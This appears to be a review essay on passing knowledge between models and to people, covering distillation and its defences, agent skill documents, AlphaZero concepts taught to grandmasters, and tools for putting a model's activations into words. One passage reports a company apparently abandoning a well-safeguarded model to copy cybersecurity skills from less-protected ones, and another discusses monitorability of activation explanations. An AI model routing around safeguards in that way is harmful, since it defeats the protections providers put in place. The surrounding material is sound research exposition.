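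Anthropic also claims that a model distilled from a leading one can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student learns a general skill in reasoning. However, in experiments by Li, Kong and colleagues, students whose teacher came from a different base model improved mainly on the kind of problem they had practised. Those experiments used on-policy distillation on mathematics, so they don't settle whether Anthropic's claim is true, but they are a reason to want its figures.

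### Hiding the reasoning

The strong results from training on R1's text depended on R1's full reasoning being available. Several American companies withhold their models' full reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. Claude, for example, now gives a summary instead.

Suppose a model has to multiply 37 by 46. In its trace, it might work out 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 6 = 222, then add them to get 1,702. A summary of the trace might include only the fact that the model split the multiplication into parts and added them. A student trained on the trace learns to write down each intermediate result and use it in the next step. If the student is trained on the summary instead, it has to learn to produce 1,702 without those results, which is much harder, and on a long problem it may learn to state conclusions it has not worked out.

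Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much this reduces transfer, and the closest evidence is indirect. In experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues, large student models learned more from long reasoning than from short solutions, while the smallest learned more from short solutions. Summaries may therefore be a real obstacle for a rival training a large model but hardly any for one training a small model. However, the short solutions in that study came from a different teacher, so they were not summaries of the long reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges that several companies obtained full reasoning traces even though it hides them.

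Users also lose information when they see only a summary of the model's reasoning. A programmer who gets a wrong answer may be unable to find the step where the model went wrong, and someone checking the model's conduct has less to read.

Help Net Security lists further measures that the agencies recommend against suspected distillation. Providers can limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style of answers, reach correct answers by different routes, or switch an account to a weaker model without telling its owner. In confirmed cases, they can alter the answers themselves. Maze experiments by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues offer some support for inconsistency as a defence, because traces that were usually right and sometimes wrong misled student models more than traces that were always irrelevant, though the experiments used only small models and one kind of puzzle.

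Such measures are risky for ordinary customers because, as Toner warned, many ways of blocking distillation will probably also flag legitimate use. In a hypothetical case, 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are distilling, and its detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 999 innocent accounts, so about 91% of the customers who get worse answers have done nothing wrong. They can't appeal if the provider doesn't tell them they were flagged.

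A successful defence may also shift the copying to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected. Partly for this reason, Anthropic and the agencies want companies to share what they learn about such campaigns.

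## Written skills and notes passed from one model to another

A model can also pass on what it has learned by writing instructions for another model. Developers call these instructions a skill document, or a skill. Most skills are for agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop. The model takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action.

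### What a skill contains

In the common Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold reference material and scripts for the agent to run.

Much of the research uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. The model enters one command at a time and gets back a short description of what happened. An invented skill for it might look like this:

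```
name: household-tasks
description: Use for text games about finding, cleaning,
  heating, cooling and placing objects in a house.

1. Search the likeliest places first. Open every closed
   drawer, cupboard or fridge before moving on.
2. Take the object as soon as you find it. Never put it
   back where it came from.
3. To heat it, carry it to the microwave. To cool it, use
   the fridge. To clean it, use the sink.
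4. If the task asks for two objects, deliver the first,
   then go back for the second.
5. Copy commands exactly as the game lists them.
```

At first, an agent typically sees only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task seems to match one, the agent requests the full text, and the software adds it to the model's input. This lets an agent have many skills without filling its input with irrelevant instructions.

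The agent may also fail to open a skill it needs. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on four office and programming tasks. The agent passed 17 of 32 runs when the skill was in the prompt, and 4 of 12 when the skill was only a file in its working folder. In runs of the second kind, it opened the file only about half the time. Most researchers put the whole skill in the prompt, so their results don't include this failure.

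### From experience to a lesson

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. First, an agent attempts a set of tasks while the software records every action and whether the attempt succeeded. Second, a model reads each record separately and notes what worked and what went wrong. It then merges the notes into a single list, removing duplicates and generalising, and writes the list up as a skill. The rule about closed drawers, for example, might come from a dozen games in which the agent searched only the open shelves. Third, an agent receives the skill and attempts new tasks.

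Skills extracted only from failed attempts did worst, but the best mix of failures and successes depended on the task. For household tasks, the best skills came from mostly failed attempts, because the failures exposed invalid commands and dead ends. Skills for spreadsheets and software repairs required a higher share of successes.

Agents can also keep notes from one round of practice to the next. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) puts a set of notes between the raw records and the skill. After each round, one model updates the notes on recurring mistakes and useful strategies. Another model reads the notes and proposes a single change to the skill. The software keeps the change only if the agent's score on a separate set of tasks improves. The notes stay even when the change fails, along with a record of the failure.

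In one run on ALFWorld, the model Qwen-3.6-27B kept picking up an object and putting it back. The first proposed skill, a general one about acting towards the goal, did not help. The second, which contained a specific rule against returning an item to its original location, passed. A later round added a rule to perform each operation only once per item.

On four benchmarks, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 40.4% without a skill, 48.7% with skills developed without lasting notes, and 63.7% with skills developed from lasting notes. The last score fell to 60.9% when the agent could also read the notes while practising. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent then solved some tasks from the notes, so its records showed less about what the skill was missing.

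### The same document in different models

Swadha and colleagues tried to turn trained weights back into text, the reverse of context distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,477 expert ALFWorld games using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. This raised the model's success rate on 134 new games from 25.4% to 81.3%. They then had a Claude agent run the original and trained models, look for situations where they acted differently, and write a skill of up to about 800 words.

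Across six attempts, the resulting skills raised the original model's success rate to 58.1% on average, though the rate with individual skills ranged from 42% to 72%. The average gain was 58% of the gain from training.

The researchers chose one of these skills by its results on practice games and gave it, unchanged, to other models. For comparison, they also gave each model three complete expert games to read. The success rates were (in percent):

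| Model | Nothing added | Skill document | Three expert games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 54.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.2 | 66.4 | 39.6 |

The last two models cannot load the adapter, which fits only Qwen2.5-7B. But the size of their gains is somewhat misleading, because without help they failed mostly by entering invalid commands, and any skill corrects that.

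Scores on ALFWorld also depend heavily on the software around the model. Without a written skill, Qwen3.5-4B won 2% of games in this experiment, 24% in the WikiSkill experiments and 61% in a third study that let it act by writing code. So scores from different studies can't be compared, even for the same model.

It is also unclear how much of the document came from the trained model. When the Claude agent worked with an adapter trained for an unrelated task, its skills still raised success to 52.1%. In another version, the writer used scores on practice games to revise its skill over five rounds. These skills averaged 65.3% when the writer could study the trained model and 67.3% when it could not. Claude probably knew enough about households to write most of the advice itself.

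When the trained model's behaviour was arbitrary, the information in the skills clearly came from that model. One adapter had learned to convert commands for Docker, a tool for running packaged software, into configuration files with a fixed project name and other conventions that nobody could guess. Skills written from this adapter produced exactly the right file 21.2% of the time, compared with 0% for skills written from the wrong adapter.

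A recipient may also ignore a rule that the document states plainly. Swadha and colleagues trained one model to check its inventory just before the winning move, and another to look around after first picking something up. The agents studying these models stated the right rule in 10 of 12 written skills. But even when the researchers wrote the rules themselves, Qwen2.5-7B followed the first in only 3% of games and the second in 19%.

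### When a skill makes the recipient worse

Tang and colleagues gave skills that Qwen-3.5-4B had developed from its own practice to four stronger models. Each cell gives the success rate without and with the small model's skill (in percent):

| Recipient | Mathematics | Household tasks | Long documents | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B itself | 29.1 → 49.7 | 24.4 → 53.7 | 30.2 → 28.5 | 14.6 → 21.1 |
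| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2 → 61.0 | 34.7 → 69.2 | 35.9 → 40.3 | 24.3 → 25.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9 → 62.6 | 52.8 → 72.1 | 42.1 → 52.9 | 40.8 → 40.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9 → 73.1 | 50.4 → 66.9 | 43.3 → 42.1 | 48.3 → 37.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.0 → 67.5 | 85.9 → 87.3 | 48.6 → 48.5 | 50.5 → 18.1 |

The mathematics skill helped every model, and Gemma did better with it than with a skill developed from its own practice (56.7%). On spreadsheets, models that did better without help benefited less, and Gemini lost almost two-thirds of its score. The small model had learned workarounds for its own weaknesses, such as writing Python one line at a time. These workarounds kept Gemini from writing a complete script, and the extra diagnostic steps could use up its limited actions before it finished.

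The long-document skill slightly lowered the small model's own score but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's by almost 11 points. According to Tang and colleagues, small models lose track of detailed search instructions in a long text and go back to reading it in their usual way. A model can therefore discover a useful procedure that it cannot carry out reliably.

This kind of harm, called negative transfer, is common even when a skill comes from the recipient's own attempts. Huang and colleagues tested 150 combinations of skill writer, recipient and type of task, and the skill lowered the score in a quarter of them. The share was 13% for spreadsheets and 47% for household tasks. The models that performed best did not always write the most helpful skills. GPT-5.4 scored highest on spreadsheets without a skill, but its spreadsheet skills helped least, raising scores by an average of 1.7 points. Those written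 by the much lighter Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite helped most, raising scores by an average of 5.9 points.

Results conflict on which models' attempts produce the best skills. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found that records of weaker models' attempts produced more transferable skills than records from stronger models, perhaps because imperfect attempts show more of what can go wrong. Skills developed from a single model's records scored between 36.0% and 59.4% on new tasks, while those developed from several models' records scored 73.1%.

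Huang and colleagues got the opposite result on spreadsheets. They had the same model write one skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from Qwen3.5-9B's, the weakest model. The first skill helped all six recipients, by up to 9.5 points, but the second made some of them worse. The comparison involved only two skills, and successful examples matter more than failures on spreadsheet tasks. Weak models may be better sources for tasks where they still succeed sometimes and their mistakes are instructive. Combining records from several models seems safer.

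A skill can also become too specialised. Belikova and colleagues used the work of two professions to develop two versions of a skill for handling PDF files. The project managers' version raised scores on project-management tasks by 11.7 points, and the data scientists' version raised scores on data-science tasks by 6.2 points. Swapping the two lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries for executives, whereas data scientists needed to extract data for analysis.

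### The steps that strong models leave out

People and models often write skills for a strong model and test them on it. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the strong model adds necessary steps that the skill doesn't mention. Told to edit a spreadsheet, it might inspect the layout first and reopen the saved file afterwards to check the result. A weaker model given the same skill may skip both steps. In one case, a weak model checked only that the workbook recalculated without an error message, which did not show whether the new values were right.

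To locate the missing steps, Lan and colleagues had a model convert each agent's record into a list of labelled steps, such as preparing, acting, checking and saving. They then paired up the steps of the strong and weak agents, in order, at the lowest total cost. If the strong agent took m steps and the weak agent n, the distance between them is

(cost of imperfect pairs + number of unpaired steps) / (m + n)

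A pair scores 0 if the two steps match fully, and up to 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the strong agent opens the workbook, inspects it, writes a formula, checks the result and saves, while the weak agent only opens, writes and saves. Three steps match and two have no partner, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25.

The distance measures how far the procedures differ overall, and the unmatched steps point to what the document needs. One model looks for gaps that matter across several tasks, and another edits the skill to close them, for example by requiring a check and specifying when it is complete. The weak agent tries again with the new version, and after up to six rounds the researchers keep the version that scored best on separate tasks. The results were (in percent):

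| Weak model and task | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Treasury documents | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, data analysis | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Treasury documents | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, data analysis | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
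| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

The original skills improved the strong models' scores in every test but lowered the weak models' scores in six of eight. With the repaired skills, the weak models scored higher than with no skill in all eight tests, though some gains were tiny. On Treasury documents, GPT-4.1-mini got only one more answer right out of 70 than it did with no skill.

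Following the strong model's procedure more closely was not enough to succeed. On spreadsheets, the original skill halved GPT-5.4-mini's distance from the strong agent, from 0.227 to 0.111, but the model's success rate fell by 8.5 points. It took more of the same kinds of steps as the strong agent but probably did some of them badly. A document can add a missing step, but it helps much less if the model can't perform that step. The method also needs a strong model that can already do the tasks.

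The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped the strong model, GPT-5.4, whose success rate rose from 67.5% with the original skill to between 76.5% and 81.3%, presumably because it had sometimes skipped the same steps. The repairs spelled out steps that a strong model takes when it succeeds, unlike Qwen-3.5-4B's detailed spreadsheet skill, which contained habits that only a weak model needs and made Gemini perform worse.

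### Scripts instead of instructions

Another way to avoid missing steps is to put the procedure into a program. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected records of tasks that GPT-4o had completed and used a model to rewrite each one as a program. It split the programs into parts that each had a single purpose, such as finding an object, and grouped the parts that followed the same pattern. One pattern is to go to the next place, open it if possible, look for the object, and repeat until it is found. A model wrote a general script for each common pattern, and the system kept only the scripts that worked on separate tasks.

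For ALFWorld, this produced only five scripts. An agent could call each script as a single action, which carried out as many as 33 commands. Six models used the scripts unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, and GPT-4o's own from 96.3% to 99.3%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, GPT-4o improved from 23.9% to 29.1%, but GPT-4o-mini did not improve. Scripts suit ALFWorld's simulated house because a given command always has the same effect there and the same few procedures recur.

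Grouping the records mattered more than using code. When Guo and colleagues wrote scripts from each game separately, they got 43 scripts that overlapped, and GPT-4o's success rate fell to 53.0%, far below its rate with no scripts. When they grouped the records but left the procedures as text, GPT-4o succeeded in 97.0% of games, only three fewer games than with code.

### Documents compared with trained weights

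On ALFWorld, the trained weights were better overall than any document Swadha and colleagues tested, but they won different games. The documents in this comparison are the 12 that Claude wrote with the trained model available and revised using practice scores. The success rates were (in percent):

| Task | Games | Original model | Trained weights | Documents, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 24 | 50 | 100 | 84 |
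| Examine an object under a light | 18 | 6 | 56 | 64 |
| Clean an object and deliver it | 31 | 16 | 100 | 69 |
| Heat an object and deliver it | 23 | 39 | 100 | 75 |
| Cool an object and deliver it | 21 | 19 | 100 | 54 |
| Deliver two objects | 17 | 24 | 0 | 35 |

Training taught the model long, fixed sequences of actions that it often failed to complete when following written instructions. But the model had occasionally succeeded at tasks with two objects, and after training it no longer did. A document can fix that with one sentence telling the model to go back for the second object.

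Adding a 148-word written skill to the trained model's prompt raised its wins from 109 to 115 of the 134 games, but an 847-word skill lowered them to 96. The model had trained without any instructions in its prompt, and the researchers think the long skill made the prompt too different from those it saw in training.

Documents can also work better than weights. Swadha and colleagues took 41 skills from a public benchmark and used context distillation to train an adapter on the behaviour each one produced. On 323 tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 55.5% without a skill, 77.0% with the document in its prompt, and 68.0% with the better version of the adapter, which kept 58% of the document's benefit. The ALFWorld adapter had the advantage of learning from expert games instead of from a document.

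People can read a document before using it and change a rule by editing a line. Adapters are much harder to inspect. Swadha and colleagues trained models to write out the instructions behind an adapter. They recovered at least 90% of the text from large enough adapters that had learned to recite their document, but only 1% to 2% from adapters trained only on behaviour.

Reading a skill is a poor way to predict whether it will help. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, about as often as guessing. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. The useful skills tended to describe a specific failure and how to fix it, such as storing a calculated value when the program that opens the spreadsheet won't evaluate formulas.

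GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 73.8% when it was instructed to look for specific failures, concrete actions and warnings about risky actions. That figure may be too high, because the researchers derived these criteria from pairs in the same experiment. Adding the criteria to the skill writer's prompt is a better test, and it improved the results in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average. The experiment included no human reviewers, who might judge skills better than GPT-5.4 did.

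The cost of a document depends on how often the model has to process it. Suppose a skill has 1,000 tokens and the model processes it again at each of a task's 20 actions, for a total of 20,000 extra tokens. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed. If the 19 repeats are charged at a tenth of the price, the skill costs as much as 1,000 + 19 × 100, or 2,900, full-price tokens. Trained weights add no text, but a developer has to train them again for each new base model.

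A good skill may also shorten a task enough to offset its own cost. With the scripts from Guo and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B needed 3.4 turns per household game instead of 10.8, and the cost per game fell by 41%. On website tasks, GPT-4o also took fewer turns, but its cost rose by 5.5%.

### Instruction files in software repositories

Many software projects keep a file, often named AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding agents. It usually lists the commands for building and testing the program, the project's conventions, and anything the agent should leave alone. A skill loads only when a task calls for it, but agents normally read the repository file at the start of every task, so each unnecessary line gives them more text to process every time.

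The skill experiments did not test these files directly. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Skills extracted from earlier fixes improved results in 26 of 30 combinations of writer and recipient, but the average gain was about 2 percentage points. These skills covered fixes in general, while a repository file can include details of a single project.

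Belikova and colleagues also found that skills helped less in software engineering than in most other professions, probably because models already program well without them. But revising the skills once, based on the agents' failures, helped more in software engineering than in most other professions.

A repository file is probably most useful for what an agent cannot work out from the code, as with the Docker conventions. A project may require a particular test command or forbid changes to a folder that another program generates. General advice about writing clean code is unlikely to add much. Even a necessary rule may need an automatic check, since Qwen2.5-7B often failed to follow rules stated outright in its prompt.

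## Extracting a model's concepts and teaching them to people

A skill document can pass on only what its writer can put into words. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, doesn't produce text, and its best ideas may not have names. To teach these ideas to people, researchers first have to find them in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given position.

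AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

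Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. They assume the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, much like the steering vectors in the research on subliminal learning. Their method will miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

AlphaZero's search provides the raw material. From a given position it explores many lines (sequences of moves) and prefers one of them. If a concept is the reason for the preference, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore look for a vector v that solves

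minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T

where z⁺_t is the list of activations at one layer after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻_t is the same for the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, so v is sparse. If the plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. (Taken literally, the conditions also allow a vector of zeros, so a working version needs some rule to exclude it, such as a minimum difference between the two sides.)

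Here is an invented example with three activations and a minimum difference of 1:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, −2, 0 |
| Second position | 2, 5, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 0 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line in both cases. The second is higher in one case and lower in the other, and the third never differs between lines. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (1, 0, 0).

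Real layers have thousands of activations, so many vectors fit a single pair of lines. The researchers added more rejected lines that branch off at later moves, and each one ruled out some of the vectors that fit by accident. They also tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. About ten examples were often enough for simple concepts, such as the presence of a particular piece.

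### Two filters

Most of the vectors found this way are of no use to a chess player. Some represent familiar ideas, and others apply to only one position. To find more useful ones, Schut and colleagues searched only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, one clearly better than the other, chose different moves. Then they applied two filters.

The first is teachability. For each concept, the researchers collected example positions in which v satisfied the same inequalities. As the student, they used the most recent version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the examples by ordinary distillation, teaching it to match the final version's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. After 50 passes through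 a small set of examples, students performed at a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues report this figure together with the 20% rule, so many concepts may have dropped out because no suitable student existed rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The second filter is novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and as many from grandmasters' games. From each set of activations they computed basis vectors, a list of directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. They then tried to rebuild v from k of the directions in each list:

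novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. People may still have had the idea already, since AlphaZero might use a known idea more often or in unusual positions. The researchers accept that judging novelty is partly subjective and that many of the concepts combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways.

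### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. The players received no names or descriptions for the concepts, so they had to work out from the moves what the puzzles had in common.

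Schut and colleagues report the number of puzzles each player solved, without saying which player was which:

| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the natural move for White puts a bishop on the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen and still have the better position, whereas without the pawn's advance White would be losing. Chess players have long provoked weaknesses, but using one to prepare a slow, strategic queen sacrifice is new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the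 lesson and two of four after it.

Another concept, accepting fewer pawns than the opponent in return for more space, did not transfer. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later puzzle, thinking Black could keep the extra pawn.

The gains are encouraging, but the statistical evidence is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. The published paper gives the average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to a gain of 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average could still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives a borderline result.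 If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

The study also had no control group, which the ultra-strong criterion for machine learning requires. The final puzzles may have been easier by chance, since random assignment does little to balance sets of four. The lesson may also have taught the players to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before taking the same final test, as in the experiment with student networks.

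The study also counts a puzzle as solved only if the player chooses AlphaZero's move, so it measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength. In their comments on the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which counted as a failure. They may have learned more than their scores show, or they may have noticed the idea without trusting it. AlphaZero also plays as if its opponent will make no mistakes, and it never tires. A person with limited time may do better with a simpler plan that AlphaZero ranks slightly lower.

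### What professional Go players picked up

People usually learn from a superhuman program by studying its games and using it to evaluate positions, without anyone extracting concepts for them. In 2016, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and became associated with better decisions.

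This sample is far larger than four grandmasters, and it comes from real play. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. The researchers say only that superhuman AI "may have improved human decision-making". As in the chess study, a program sets the standard, so players who imitate programs will tend to score well. An average over whole games also combines two kinds of learning. Professionals can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they are good, or they can grasp a principle and use it in a position no program has shown them, and only the second resembles what the grandmasters had to do.

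Records of Go games don't show who learned from whom, so they can't settle whether people would preserve a machine's discovery if they had to pass it on themselves. Researchers can study this with transmission chains, in which the first person learns a strategy from a machine, the second learns it from the first, and so on. For comparison, other chains start without a machine. The strategy survives only if every person in the chain can both use it and teach it. If each handover has a 90% chance of success, the strategy will survive ten handovers in only about 35% of chains. Go players are in a better position than people in these chains because each new player can learn directly from the program.

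### Turning a network into an equation or a tree

Researchers can distil some networks into a model short enough for people to read. A decision tree is one such student. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Another is an equation. A search program tries many combinations of variables and operations, and looks for a low value of

error against the network + λ × complexity

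where complexity might be the number of symbols in the equation. A larger λ gives shorter equations that fit less well.

A pendulum shows what this costs. Suppose that a network has learned to predict, almost perfectly, how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, given its length L and the angle θ (in radians) at which someone releases it. The network is imaginary, but the physics is standard. With g as the acceleration due to gravity, two equations that the search might find have these errors:

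| Equation for the period | Released at 20° | At 60° | At 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g) | 0.8% | 6.8% | 15.3% |
| 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16) | Under 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The shorter equation is easy to remember and helps a student see, for instance, that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. But it leaves out the effect of the angle, and the researchers would hardly have noticed this if they had tested the equation only on small swings.

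A tree could correct the short equation by checking only whether the angle is below 45°. If it is, the tree multiplies the result by 1.02, and otherwise by 1.11. The error then stays below 7% for every angle up to 90°, but the predicted period jumps at 45°. A real pendulum's period has no such jump, so someone who learned physics from this tree would learn something false.

Equations suit problems where a few variables combine in a regular way. The logic programs in the chemistry trial by Ai and colleagues likewise worked because a short rule governed the answers. A short formula is unlikely to explain AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, which depends on where a dozen pieces stand.

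### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers can ask a language model directly what it has learned, but its answer may be wrong. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test such answers.

The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. The researchers train only the new word's embedding and leave the model's other weights unchanged. They use examples of the concept, without giving the model a definition. Each example has a question, a request such as "Give me a ~ answer" with the new word in place of the ~, and an answer that shows the concept. To teach the idea of a single-sentence answer, they use only answers that are one sentence long.

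The researchers then ask the model what the word means. They put twelve questions to it, and a stronger model condenses its replies into an instruction. In the last step, which they call plug-in evaluation, they replace the word with the instruction and check whether the model behaves the same way. The score works like the performance gap recovered: 0% means no change from the model's ordinary behaviour, and 100% means that the answers show the concept as strongly as the training examples did. They ran the same test with single-word synonyms that the model suggested:

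| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the word itself. The exception was the habit of saying "like", which the model had acquired but could not describe well. The stronger model may also have helped in some cases by noticing the style of the replies as well as their content.

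The method began when the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They took this for a mistake but tried it anyway. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and told the reader to repeat. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the work for general readers, asking Gemma outright for a single sentence doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

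Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They relied on their own judgement that "lack" makes no sense to people here, and did not test it on readers. Still, the example shows a weakness in using plug-in evaluation to predict what people will understand. A description can pass because it has the right effect on a model, even if a person who read it would learn nothing or get the wrong idea.

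New words may be most useful for concepts that people have no word for. In another experiment, the concept was an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to an ordinary one. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used a trained word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples. People could use the word to control this property, but they could not learn from it what the property consists of.

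### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed a newer method that describes a model's activations in ordinary English and checks how much of the information in them the description preserves (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations. The two train together, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activations.

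The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average. The Claude models in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. Before this training, both copies learn from summaries of the text the model had just read, which alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. A good part of the final score may therefore reflect what the model had read rather than what it was working out.

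The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In a separate test, Claude was about to finish a rhyme, and the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

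The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description has to identify the activations to score well, but it can do so without containing anything true about what they do. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies one book among millions but doesn't describe its contents. The text stays readable only because of the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from that style. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His descriptions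 identified the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

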